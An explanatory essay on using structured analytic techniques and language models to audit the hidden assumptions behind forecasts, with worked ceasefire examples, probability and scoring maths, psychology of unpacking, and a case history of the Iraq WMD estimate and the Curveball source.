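# AI Systems as Auditors of the Hidden Assumptions Behind Human Forecasts

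## What it means to audit the assumptions behind a forecast

An assumption audit is a procedure in which people list the assumptions behind a forecast, challenge them and work out what follows for the forecast. Intelligence agencies teach their analysts several such procedures, called structured analytic techniques, which make analysts write down their reasoning so that colleagues can criticize it. The CIA's manual on these techniques, *A Tradecraft Primer*, justifies them on the grounds that analysts work from incomplete and ambiguous information and that the human mind has limits. Military and business planners use a version too. A group needs an hour or two for the simplest audits and up to a day for the more elaborate ones. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce the same lists and tables in minutes. Whether these audits improve forecasts depends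 on what the procedures do and how we define improvement.

A hidden assumption is a belief that a forecast depends on but that the forecaster has not stated or examined. For example, an analyst of a fictional war might write, "80% that the ceasefire holds for six months." The analyst is assuming that both governments gain more from quiet than from fighting, that their local commanders obey orders, that the foreign state paying the fighters' wages will keep paying, that neither side is using the truce to rearm secretly, and that the president who signed the truce will stay in office. The analyst is also assuming that "holds" has a definite meaning, but the analyst might count a night of shelling as a violation that doesn't end the truce, while the minister who reads the report counts it as the end of the truce.

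### The key assumptions check

The most direct way to bring such beliefs out is the key assumptions check. Analysts first write their current judgment where everyone can see it. They then list every premise, stated or not, that must be true for the judgment to stand. They ask why each premise must be true and whether it would stay true under all conditions. Finally, they remove the premises the judgment doesn't need and note what information would overturn each of the rest. These steps come from mattdot's online study notes, *Key Assumptions Check*, which also suggest questions such as whether an assumption could have been true in the past but is less so now. A 2015 textbook by Beebe and Pherson, as summarized in IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check*, also has the group bring in outsiders and rate each assumption as supported, uncertain or unsupported.

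On the ceasefire, the group might rate the assumption that both governments gain from quiet as supported, because they have just signed a trade deal. It might rate the assumption that commanders obey orders as uncertain, because two units were slow to withdraw. The assumption that the foreign state keeps paying wages is unsupported, because the analyst carried it over from last year and nobody has looked at next year's budget. The group drops the assumption about the president once someone points out that the opposition also backs the truce.

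Much of the gain comes from breaking one vivid picture into parts. In 2002, police hunting a sniper around Washington, DC pictured a lone white man with military training in a white van. As mattdot shows, a check would have split this picture into five claims, some of them weak. For example, the suburbs had more than 70,000 registered white vans. The sniper was a Black man with an accomplice, in a blue Chevrolet. Because this breakdown was made after the answer was known, the case illustrates the method but does not test it.

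### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The key assumptions check examines the assumptions behind a single judgment, while analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) compares several rival explanations or outcomes. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised ACH because he saw that most analysts pick the answer they suspect, find evidence that fits it, and stop, without noticing that the same evidence fits other answers too.

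Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* has eight steps. Analysts (1) brainstorm possible hypotheses, preferably in a mixed group, and (2) list the evidence and arguments for and against each, including their own assumptions and any expected evidence that is missing. They (3) draw a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, then work across each row to check whether that item is consistent with each hypothesis. They (4) reword hypotheses where necessary and delete rows that fit every hypothesis equally well, since these don't help them choose. They then (5) try to disprove each hypothesis by working down its column, (6) check how much the result depends on a few critical items, (7) report the likelihood of all the hypotheses, and (8) name future events that would show things taking a different course.

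For the ceasefire, with a plus for "consistent" and a minus for "inconsistent", a small matrix might look like this:

| Evidence or assumption | Truce holds | One side is rearming and will attack | Leaders lose control of their units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both leaders praise the truce in public | + | + | + |
| Monitors see no troops massing | + | − | + |
| Both sides hand heavy guns to monitors | + | − | + |
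| Two units ignored orders to withdraw | − | + | + |
| Assumption: fighters' wages keep arriving | + | + | − |

The first row can be dropped because leaders would praise the truce whichever hypothesis is true. Heuer's rule is that the hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. Pluses count for much less, because almost any reasonable hypothesis can collect many of them. Here "truce holds" and "leaders lose control" tie at one minus each, but the only minus against "leaders lose control" is in the last row, which is an assumption. Without that row, "leaders lose control" has no minuses. The 80% forecast therefore depends on a belief about somebody else's budget, the kind of dependence step 6 is meant to find.

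Heuer would also ask of the second row whether monitors would expect to see troops massing if one side were hiding them. If not, the minus under "rearming" should be removed as well.

Heuer calls the count of minuses only a rough ranking and insists that the analyst makes the decision, with the matrix as an aid. He says that analysts who disagree with the result have left out some factor and should add it. This is sensible advice, but it also lets stubborn analysts add rows until the matrix supports the conclusion they wanted. Heuer concedes that no procedure guarantees a correct answer, but says ACH does guarantee "an appropriate process of analysis". Most of the later argument about the technique concerns how much that guarantee is worth.

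### Devil's advocacy

In devil's advocacy, a manager assigns someone to argue against the group's preferred view, whether or not that person believes the objection. *Instituting Devil’s Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* traces the name to the Roman Catholic Church, where an official formally titled the Promoter of the Faith documented all possible arguments against a candidate for sainthood. The *RT Handbook v6*, an Army manual for staff whose job is to challenge plans, presents devil's advocacy as an exercise in proving the opposite of a stated belief, first from the evidence already available and then from new evidence.

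The longer version in mattdot's *Devil's Advocacy* overlaps at the start with the key assumptions check. The advocate writes down the main judgment with its assumptions and evidence, and picks the one or two assumptions that look easiest to break. The advocate then looks for doubtful reports, possible deception, gaps, and anything that could support a contrary view. From this, the advocate builds the strongest alternative case and presents it in earnest.

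The advocate would challenge the ceasefire forecast by arguing that the truce collapses before the sixth month. The vulnerable assumption is that commanders obey orders. In the advocate's scenario, wages stop in the third month, unpaid units set up roadblocks to feed themselves, and a convoy shoots back. The reports of calm turn out to come from monitors who visit only by day. The group may then decide that its 80% was sound, that the 80% stands but someone must look into the night-time reports, or that the forecast has a serious flaw and has to change. mattdot lists a manager's wish to reaffirm the group's confidence as one occasion for using the technique. A manager who starts from that wish has some reason to hope for the first result, but the exercise is only worth doing if the other two were really possible.

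### Assumption-based planning

Unlike forecasters, planners have to act, and they can often protect themselves against the failure of an assumption without settling how likely it is. RAND, a research institute that works largely for the US government, developed assumption-based planning for the Army in the years around the end of the Cold War, when extrapolating from current trends had stopped working. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organization's current operations or plans, and calls it important if its negation would lead to significant changes in them.

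Auditing a plan's assumptions takes five steps. Suppose an aid agency plans to supply a hospital by road for six months, relying on a ceasefire. First, its staff identify the important assumptions, such as an open road and a willing hospital director. Second, they ask which of these a plausible event could break within the planning period. The open road is both vulnerable and, in Dewar's later term, "load-bearing", which is the kind of assumption that produces nasty surprises. Third, they choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is weakening, such as a month of unpaid wages. A signpost should be unambiguous and hard for an opponent to fake. Fourth, they take shaping actions to keep the assumption true, perhaps by pressing donors to pay the wages early. Fifth, they take hedging actions to prepare for its failure, such as storing three months of medicine at the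 hospital now. The last three steps can go in any order.

An everyday example that Dewar uses throughout *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book on the method, shows the difference between shaping and hedging. Someone who is planning a romantic dinner and has an unreliable car is shaping if they take it to the garage, and hedging if they arrange to borrow the neighbor's car.

Dewar reports that a typical application turns up at least one or two assumptions that are load-bearing, vulnerable and unstated. In late 2000, one manufacturing company's plans assumed the economy would keep booming. The head of planning seemed taken aback to hear this, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. This is a developer's account of a client, so it is only an illustration, but it shows that an outsider can be useful when planners don't recognize their own assumptions.

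### Four jobs, and which of them a language model can do

An audit involves four jobs: listing the assumptions, choosing the ones that matter, judging how likely each is to be true, and revising the forecast. The techniques do not cover them equally. The key assumptions check lists assumptions well and rates their likelihood coarsely, but it has no rule for converting "unsupported" into a new percentage. ACH helps most with choosing, because the analyst searches for the few rows of the matrix that decide the result. A devil's advocate examines one or two assumptions in depth and leaves the group to revise the forecast. Assumption-based planning covers the first three jobs, but then revises a plan rather than a forecast.

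Anyone can ask a language model to do all four. Listing suits it best, because a model can read the analyst's paragraph and write out the assumptions the argument needs. That list may still differ from what the analyst believes, since a written argument is often a tidied version of the reasoning behind it. Choosing is harder to hand over, because the analyst would have to tell the model how much weight they put on each belief. Judging likelihood requires evidence. The model may have, or be able to look up, the base rate (how often ceasefires last six months in general), but it will not have the secret report on the wages unless someone supplies it. For revising, a model will produce a new percentage on request, but whether the number should change depends partly on how far the original 80% already allowed for the risk.

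In a small trial in 2025, Scott Roberts built a tool that used GPT-4, a model now several generations old, to run the key assumptions check on a published report about North Korean IT workers. It produced about 30 assumptions of "varying quality", according to mattdot's notes. The tool split the report into chunks to fit the model's limits, so the model often flagged claims as assumptions when the report supported them with evidence elsewhere. Newer models can read far longer texts, which should remove that fault. The uneven quality is the more interesting problem, because the analyst still has to choose among the 30 assumptions.

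Framing comes before any of these jobs. It means deciding which question people ask, which options count and which assumptions are open to challenge. *A Tradecraft Primer* (Defense Intelligence Agency, 2008) gives examples of badly framed questions. "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" assumes that the weapons are there. "When China launches rockets into Taiwan, will the Taiwanese government collapse?" assumes that the attack will happen. "Will the ceasefire hold for six months?" is better, but it still directs attention to the truce and away from other matters, such as whether civilians are any safer under it. Drawing up the list of assumptions also involves framing, since beliefs left off the list go unchallenged.

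### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the audit persuades the analyst to lower the probability that the truce will hold from 80% to 65%. Researchers usually judge whether such a change is an improvement with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. The original forecast scores (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 if the truce holds and (0.80 − 0)² = 0.64 if it collapses. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

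The revised forecast scores about 0.12 if the truce holds and 0.42 if it collapses. The audit therefore worsens the analyst's score a little if the truce holds and improves it by a good deal more if the truce collapses. On average, the revision improves the score only if the true chance of the truce holding is below 72.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. The outcome of a single ceasefire cannot show whether that is the case, so experiments need many questions.

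Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an analyst gives fifty events an 80% chance and about forty happen, the analyst is well calibrated at that level. But if 60% of ceasefires last six months, an analyst who says 60% for every ceasefire will be well calibrated but no help in telling a strong truce from a weak one.

### What US analysts must do about assumptions

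American intelligence analysts work under a written standard on this subject, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). It stems from a 2004 law that drew on the findings of the commissions on the September 11 attacks and on weapons of mass destruction (Belfer Center, 2024). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued the first version in 2007. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), has since had technical amendments.

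ICD 203 defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". Analysts must keep them distinct from the underlying intelligence. They should state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills a key gap in the information, explain how the judgment would change if it proves wrong and, where appropriate, identify indicators that would change the judgment. They should also assess plausible alternatives. For the ceasefire, an analyst would state that the forecast assumes the wages will continue, explain what happens if they stop, and note that the paymaster's budget should be watched. The directive does not prescribe a technique for meeting these requirements, and analysts can only state assumptions they have noticed.

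ODNI also defines probability terms. "Likely" means 55 to 80% and "very likely" means 80 to 95%, so the ceasefire forecast falls on the border, and two careful readers could describe it with different terms. Analysts may also state their confidence in the basis for a judgment, meaning the quality of its sources and logic, but not in the same sentence as a likelihood.

### Four things a study can measure

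ODNI checks compliance by having reviewers score finished reports against its standards. Critics of the reviewers' scale include van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale*, but even a perfect scale would measure the report and not the forecast. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, by a separate RAND team (Artner, Girven and Bruce), found that the agencies' review programs do not attempt to assess whether the analysis was accurate.

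Researchers have measured four possible outcomes of an audit, sometimes one without the others. The Brier score measures the first, accuracy. The second is the quality of the written report, meaning whether it names its assumptions, covers alternatives and argues clearly. The third is confidence, or how sure the forecaster feels, which can change when accuracy does not. The fourth is satisfaction, or whether the people involved found the exercise useful. A result on one does not establish a result on the others. Dewar and colleagues write that nothing in the short term can prove that a planning method works, so they rely on whether planners find it useful, and by that measure they call theirs a success.

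An audit can easily make a forecast more convincing without making it more accurate. Suppose the ceasefire analyst runs every procedure above, fills in the matrix, hears out the devil's advocate and leaves the forecast at 80%. The report now has a section on assumptions, and reviewers score it higher. The analyst feels surer and the minister is pleased. In the fifth month the truce collapses, and the forecast scores 0.64, as it would have without the audit. One bad outcome proves little, since a sound 80% forecast fails one time in five. If the same pattern held across hundreds of forecasts, the audit would be false rigor, a procedure that makes a judgment look better founded without making it more accurate. Artner and colleagues describe one way this can happen, warning that the techniques are unlikely to help once they turn into "box-checking exercises".

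## What probability theory says an audit can and cannot do

The analyst who gave the ceasefire an 80% chance took for granted that a foreign state would keep paying the fighters' wages. If an audit reveals this assumption, probability theory determines exactly how far the forecast should move, provided the analyst can supply three numbers.

Let F stand for the event in the forecast (the truce holds for six months) and A for the assumption (the wages keep arriving). P(F|A) is the probability of F if A is true. The truce can hold with the wages paid or without them, and adding the two routes gives the law of total probability:

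P(F) = P(F|A) × P(A) + P(F|not A) × P(not A)

The analyst's 80% turns out to be P(F|A), the truce's chance if the money arrives. If the analyst, when asked, puts the chance of payment at 70% and the truce's chance without it at 20%, then P(F) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The audit lowers the forecast by 18 percentage points without any new intelligence.

### Which assumptions matter

Those 18 points are the doubt about the assumption (30%) multiplied by the difference it makes (80% minus 20%, or 60 points). If either is close to zero, so is the correction. The analyst might give the president only an even chance of staying in office. But because the opposition also backs the truce, the forecast might be 80% with the president and 78% without, a correction of one point. The truce would be very unlikely to survive the collapse of the foreign state, but if the chance of that collapse is one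 in a thousand, the analyst can ignore it.

Dewar calls an assumption "vulnerable" if it could fail and "load-bearing" if the plan depends on it. The ratings in a key assumptions check cover only how doubtful each assumption is, so a group that starts with the worst-rated one may spend its time on an assumption that hardly affects the forecast.

Correcting a forecast to the true probability improves its expected Brier score by the square of the correction. If the true chance is 62%, a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.268 and a forecast of 62% has 0.236, a difference of 0.18 squared, or about 0.032. A one-point correction improves the score by only 0.0001, which no realistic experiment could detect. Most of the benefit of audits should therefore come from a few large corrections, and an experiment on forecasts with few important hidden assumptions may show almost no gain even if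 the procedure works.

Most of the time, the audited forecast will also look worse. In the 70% of cases where the wages arrive, 80% was the right number, and the analyst who stuck to it scores 0.160 on average, against 0.192 for the one who revised. In the other 30%, the analyst who revised does better, with an average of 0.336 against 0.520.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains how forecasting contests make this worse. It gives the example of a system that, in September 2024, answers many questions about American politics and the economy in 2025, most of which depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster estimates each answer under both election results and averages them using the formula above. A forecaster who only wants first place should pick a winner and treat it as certain, because a lucky guess improves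 all the answers that depend on the election. A leaderboard can therefore reward an assumption that an audit would remove.

This correction assumes that the analyst took the wages for granted when giving the 80% forecast. The analyst may reply that the forecast already allowed for the money stopping, so subtracting 18 points counts the same risk twice. The formula can test this reply. If the overall chance is 80%, the chance of payment 70% and the truce's chance without payment 20%, then P(F|A) must be (0.80 − 0.06) / 0.7, or 106%, so at least one of the analyst's three numbers is wrong. If the analyst had put the truce's chance without payment at 50%, P(F|A) would be 93%, and the 80% forecast could stand.

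### What to find out next

An audit can also show the analyst what information to look for. Suppose the analyst learns for certain from the paymaster's budget whether the wages will arrive. The forecast then moves to 80% or 20%, and the expected Brier score falls from 0.236 to 0.160. This gain of 0.076, which decision theorists call the value of information, is more than twice the gain from correcting the average.

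Researchers have begun to use this quantity to score questions. *CruxBench* (2026) has language models propose cruxes, meaning sub-questions whose answers should move a forecast. It scores them by the change in price on a prediction market, where people bet on real events and the price serves as a probability. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed experts to produce sub-questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters, people who have ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, then gave their forecasts conditional on the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the average question from the interviews that resolves in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. This is weak evidence, though, because it rests on eight people's beliefs about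 how they would change their minds, and nobody can yet check those beliefs against the outcome.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) defines a crux as a point on which repeated runs of a model on the same question disagree and which could have changed the conclusion. This definition fits the two factors above. When the question is whether Frontier Airlines will go bankrupt, the airline's cash position is a crux only if the runs differ about it. But disagreement is an imperfect proxy for doubt. If thirty runs, or thirty analysts, all take the fighters' wages for granted, comparing them will never bring up the wages, even though an audit most needs to find the assumptions that everyone shares.

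### How a long list misleads

A language model can easily supply five assumptions, or thirty. Suppose the analyst accepts five and gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. A manager may mistake this for the chance that the truce holds, but the two are seldom equal.

The truce may hold even if some of the five assumptions are false. If it is certain to hold when all five are true and has a 50% chance otherwise, its overall chance is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.5, or about 80%.

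One assumption being true may also make the others more likely. Regular wages make obedient commanders more likely, and obedient commanders make it more likely that the heavy guns stay in storage. If the first assumption has a 90% chance, and each of the others has a 97% chance once the earlier ones have come true, all five hold with a probability of 0.9 × 0.97⁴, again about 80%. Five beliefs at 90% can have any joint probability from 50% to 90%, depending on how they are related. The product can also be too high, because the list may omit a sixth condition that the truce needs.

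Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, calls the misuse of products of probabilities the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2% overall. When Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

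Yudkowsky thinks Silver's main mistake was to judge the late stages as they looked in August, instead of asking how Trump would do at the convention if he had already won everything before it. He adds that when people only imagine a success, they find it hard to revise their view of the world far enough. They are also reluctant to assign probabilities like 95%, so listing enough stages can push the estimated probability of anything toward zero, and a skeptic has a motive to list more.

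One surprising nomination cannot show that the method fails in general, since 2% events sometimes happen. Yudkowsky had cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics will work as an egregious case. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities was already conditional on the earlier steps, and asked for more examples before anyone called the approach a fallacy. Kaufman is right about the mathematics, since multiplying the probabilities of the stages is valid if each one assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. The dispute is over whether people can supply such probabilities.

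Experiments on estimating quantities suggest when taking a problem apart helps. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities. Some guessed each quantity directly, and others estimated parts that multiply to give it. For the number of car accidents a year, direct guesses were off by a factor of 93 and estimates from parts by a factor of less than 2. For the yearly number of Argentine immigrants to the United States, direct guesses were off by a factor of 5 and estimates from parts by a factor of 47. Estimating from parts helped in five of six cases where the number was very large and people had little idea of it, and hurt in three of four cases where the number was small.

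MacGregor and Armstrong expect breaking an estimate into parts to help when the parts are easier to judge than the whole and their errors don't run in the same direction. If someone estimates two parts 20% too high, the product is 44% too high. If their view also holds for probabilities, there is more reason to break up the chance of a rare disaster than the chance of an ordinary ceasefire.

### How the listing itself changes the judgment

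Psychologists have found that an analyst's numbers do not stay fixed during an audit, although the arithmetic so far treats them as fixed. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. On their account, the judged probability of a description is the support that comes to mind for it, divided by the combined support for it and its rival. Listing the ways something could happen, which psychologists call unpacking, brings more support to mind.

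Suppose the analyst feels 8 units of support for "the truce holds" and 2 for "the truce collapses", which gives an 80% forecast that it holds. An audit then lists four ways the truce could collapse: unpaid units turn to robbery, one side rearms in secret, a coup removes the president, or a patrol crosses the border by mistake. If each brings 1 unit to mind, collapse now has 4 units and the forecast drops to 8/12, or 67%, even though nothing has changed in the fictional country.

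Physicians behave this way. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The other half had a list that named three more diagnoses. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, and gave gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

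In another test, each of 52 expert physicians judged the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a patient with a heart attack, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The four averages added up to 164%, and each was higher than the published frequency of that outcome. When medical students judged only two outcomes, survival or death in hospital, the averages added up to 99%. People overestimate possibilities that are described explicitly and underestimate those left vague.

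The lower forecast is probably better if the analyst had forgotten about secret rearmament, but if the analyst had already allowed for it, the list only makes collapse more vivid. A devil's advocate who presents one detailed scenario of collapse creates conditions similar to those in the heart-attack experiment, so the group should expect to overrate that scenario. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest unpacking broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. For the ceasefire, that means also listing the ways the truce could survive a missed payday.

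Unpacking also does not always raise a probability. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 students questions such as how likely it is that a cheerful eight-year-old hates some types of pets. The average answer across such questions was 56%. Naming a typical example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") hardly changed the average, but naming an untypical one ("horses or some other types of pets") lowered it to 45%, although both wordings cover the same cases. A list padded with far-fetched ways for the truce to collapse might therefore make collapse seem less likely. The uneven list from the North Korea trial could push a forecast either way. A change in the forecast after an audit is therefore not a sign that the audit has found anything.

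### Counting inconsistencies and applying Bayes' rule

ACH replaces such impressions with a count, which analysts can check against Bayes' rule. To apply the rule, they start with a prior for each hypothesis, its probability before the new evidence, which they can often take from a base rate. They multiply the prior by the likelihood of each item of evidence, which is the item's probability if the hypothesis is true. They then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

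Suppose nine in ten truces of this kind hold, and two worrying reports come in:

| | Truce holds | One side will attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood of "units ignored orders to withdraw" | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Likelihood of "fuel convoys move at night" | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Product of the three | 0.108 | 0.048 |
| Probability after the evidence | 69% | 31% |

An analyst using ACH would mark both reports as inconsistent with "truce holds", since each is less likely than not if the truce is sound, and as consistent with an attack. The attack would rank first because no reports are inconsistent with it, while two are inconsistent with the truce. But by Bayes' rule, the truce still has a 69% chance of holding. The reports should lower the forecast from 90%, but attacks are so rare that the truce is still more likely to hold.

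With even priors, the two methods would agree on the ranking, and Bayes' rule would give the attack 80%. Problems arise when one hypothesis starts out much more likely than the other. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) make this point in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, and add that the technique gives no guidance on how to revise prior beliefs. They also tested it on fifty analysts, with mixed results. An analyst could try to repair the matrix by adding a row for "most such truces hold". That would add one minus under the attack, which would still win by two to one, although the row represents odds of nine to one against an attack.

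Counting minuses also ignores the strength of the evidence. Suppose the truce and attack hypotheses start out equally likely. Two reports count slightly against the truce, each with a probability of 0.4 under the truce and 0.6 under an attack. A third counts strongly against an attack, with a probability of 0.9 under the truce and 0.05 under an attack. The truce has two minuses and the attack has one, but Bayes' rule gives the truce a probability of 89%. Heuer's caution about the count is well founded, since the count can go wrong in ordinary cases.

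Multiplying likelihoods in Bayes' rule is valid only if the items of evidence are independent given the hypothesis. If the units that ignored orders are also the ones driving the convoys, the second report adds little to the first. Counting both reports as independent puts the truce's chance of holding at 69%, while counting only one puts it at 82%. A model that lists a lot of evidence can easily list the same fact several times in different words.

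Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built these steps into a forecasting program called AuditForecast. A language model first calculates a base probability, often from market data. It then looks for factors that the calculation left out, merges or drops those that share a cause, and gives each remaining factor a multiplier on the odds. In the table above, the odds start at 9 to 1 and each report halves them.

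On questions from the prediction market Polymarket, GPT-5.4 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.134 when it searched the web and reasoned in prose to reach a probability, and 0.123 with AuditForecast. The market's prices scored 0.149. In a smaller test on 37 events, removing the check for shared causes raised the score from 0.076 to 0.082, and letting the model weigh the same factors in prose raised it about as much. Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but 37 events are too few to establish differences this small.

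### One audit for a whole group

An audit that improves every member's forecast can still make the group worse. Let the group's forecast be the plain average of its members' forecasts. Each member's error is then the group's error plus that member's distance from the average. If we square these errors and average them, the cross terms cancel, because the distances above and below the average add up to zero. That leaves an identity, which Scott Page, who studies diversity in groups at the University of Michigan, calls the diversity prediction theorem:

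group's squared error = average individual squared error − spread of the forecasts

Here the spread is the average squared distance of the members' forecasts from the group's. Suppose three people forecast 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The group's forecast is 0.7, so the spread is 0.027. The group's squared error is 0.090, which equals 0.117 minus 0.027.

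Now the three read the same audit, and all move to 0.68. The average individual error falls to 0.102. Because the spread is now zero, the group's error is also 0.102, which is worse than the 0.090 before the audit. A researcher who scored only individuals would see an improvement and miss that the group's forecast got worse.

The identity does not make disagreement good in itself. Had the audit moved everyone to 0.8, the group's error would have been 0.04, with no disagreement left at all. On a single question, the group's score depends only on where its average lands. Disagreement matters over many questions, because independent mistakes tend to cancel and shared ones do not. Page also gives the formula for this case, in which n is the number of members:

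expected group error = bias² + variance / n + covariance × (n − 1) / n

Bias is how far off a group's members are on average, variance is how much each member's error scatters, and covariance is how far their errors move together. If three unbiased members have errors with a variance of 0.04 and no covariance, the expected squared error of their average forecast is about 0.013. If a shared audit halves each member's variance to 0.02 but causes them all to make the same errors, the covariance is also 0.02, and so is the group's expected squared error, however many members it has. A hundred independent members with the original variance would have an expected squared error of 0.0004.

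Ten analysts who put the same question to the same AI model may all miss the same thing, whereas ten who each run a key assumptions check by hand will miss different things. Using different models does not fully solve this if their errors are correlated, which researchers can measure. A group can protect itself by having members write down their forecasts before they see the audit, or by giving them different audits. Neither helps if the audit was right and the members had all been wrong in the same way.

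### The size of the revision

Probability theory lets us calculate which way a forecast should move and by how much, once someone supplies the inputs, but not whether people who read an audit will move that far. For the ceasefire, the forecast should fall from 80% to 62%. Any forecast between 44% and 80% has a better expected Brier score than the original, and 44% scores the same as 80%, so the analyst can lower the forecast by up to twice the right amount before the audit does harm.

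People could adjust too little or too much. An analyst who has defended 80% in front of a minister may lower it by two points to be polite, and get almost nothing from the exercise. One who has just read a vivid account of unpaid men at roadblocks may go down to 35%. Models can also adjust too much. Cao and colleagues had another model compare AuditForecast's adjustments on stock-price questions with what later happened. It rated 73% of them right in direction and 66% about right in size. Among the rest, the forecasting model had overstated a factor much more often than it had understated one.

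## Case histories and reviews of intelligence reports

US intelligence agencies greatly expanded their use of structured analytic techniques after they misjudged Iraq's weapons, and Israel's military intelligence set up a devil's advocate office after the 1973 war. Reformers in both countries believed that an unexamined assumption had led to disaster and that a procedure for examining it would have helped. The histories support the first belief better than the second. In each case some people doubted the assumption at the time, so the value of a formal check depends on how much it would have added to their doubts.

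### Iraq's weapons before 2003

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment. They judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, had biological weapons and probably held at least 100 metric tons of chemical agents. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks in or soon after 1991 and had not tried to rebuild the nuclear program. The WMD Commission, a presidential panel, attributed much of the error to the assumption that Iraq still had banned weapons and was hiding them (*Report to the President of the United States*, 2005).

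The assumption was reasonable at first. In 1990, analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they learned that it had been much closer, and they were determined not to underestimate Iraq again. The assumption that failed in 2002 was therefore a correction of the one that failed in 1990, which is a reason to be wary of drawing a rule from a single disaster.

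Over time, analysts stopped letting evidence count against the belief that Iraq had banned weapons programs. Most agencies thought that aluminum tubes Iraq had bought were for enriching uranium. When Iraq said they were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, even though the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. In a memorandum on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories, the CIA interpreted years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the laboratories were "well hidden".

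Under Bayes' rule, a failed search for the laboratories cannot be evidence that they exist, because a search is always at least a little more likely to fail if there is nothing to find. If the laboratories are skillfully hidden, each failed search is weaker evidence against them. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that the laboratories exist, and each search has a 30% chance of finding them if they do. After five independent searches that find nothing, the analyst should be about 40% sure.

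Nearly all the evidence for the laboratories came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service interviewed him and refused to let the Americans do so. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service passed on almost 100 of his reports without checking whether he was truthful, because it considered that the analysts' job.

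Several people had doubts about Curveball, the Iraqi defector who described mobile biological weapons laboratories. An American official who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign service handling him had said he spoke none. In 2001, satellite images showed a wall across the path that the laboratories supposedly used, and analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to fool the satellites. In April 2002, a second foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of his reporting but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators. That autumn, a representative of the service handling him told a CIA division chief over lunch that he might be making things up.

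These doubts led to a heated exchange at a CIA meeting on December 19, 2002. An operations officer argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball and that the agency should not rely on him. A weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated by another source. The analyst prevailed, and the official who had called the meeting played down the doubts in his summary. A sincere dissenter had in effect challenged the CIA's key assumption, but the agency kept it.

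Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated Curveball's claims to the United Nations in February 2003. The division chief recalls warning the CIA's director and his deputy beforehand, but neither remembers it. When the CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. His employer in Iraq had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the secret program began there, and he was abroad when the fatal accident he claimed to have seen supposedly happened.

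The Carnegie Endowment (2005) drew attention to a passage late in the WMD Commission's report about two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" over Curveball. At least one of them raised the matter after the invasion, so this treatment cannot explain the prewar estimate, but it shows that dissent could harm an analyst's career. The commission found no sign that political pressure had changed any judgment, though it conceded that analysts worked in an environment that did not encourage skepticism.

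Curveball's reliability was a load-bearing assumption, in Dewar's sense, for judgments about Iraq's chemical program as well as its biological one. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the panel that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" toward the view that Iraq had little of a chemical program. They moved back after Curveball's reports, reasoning that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical weapons too. A key assumptions check might have exposed this dependence, which readers could not see because the estimate attributed the mobile laboratories to several sources.

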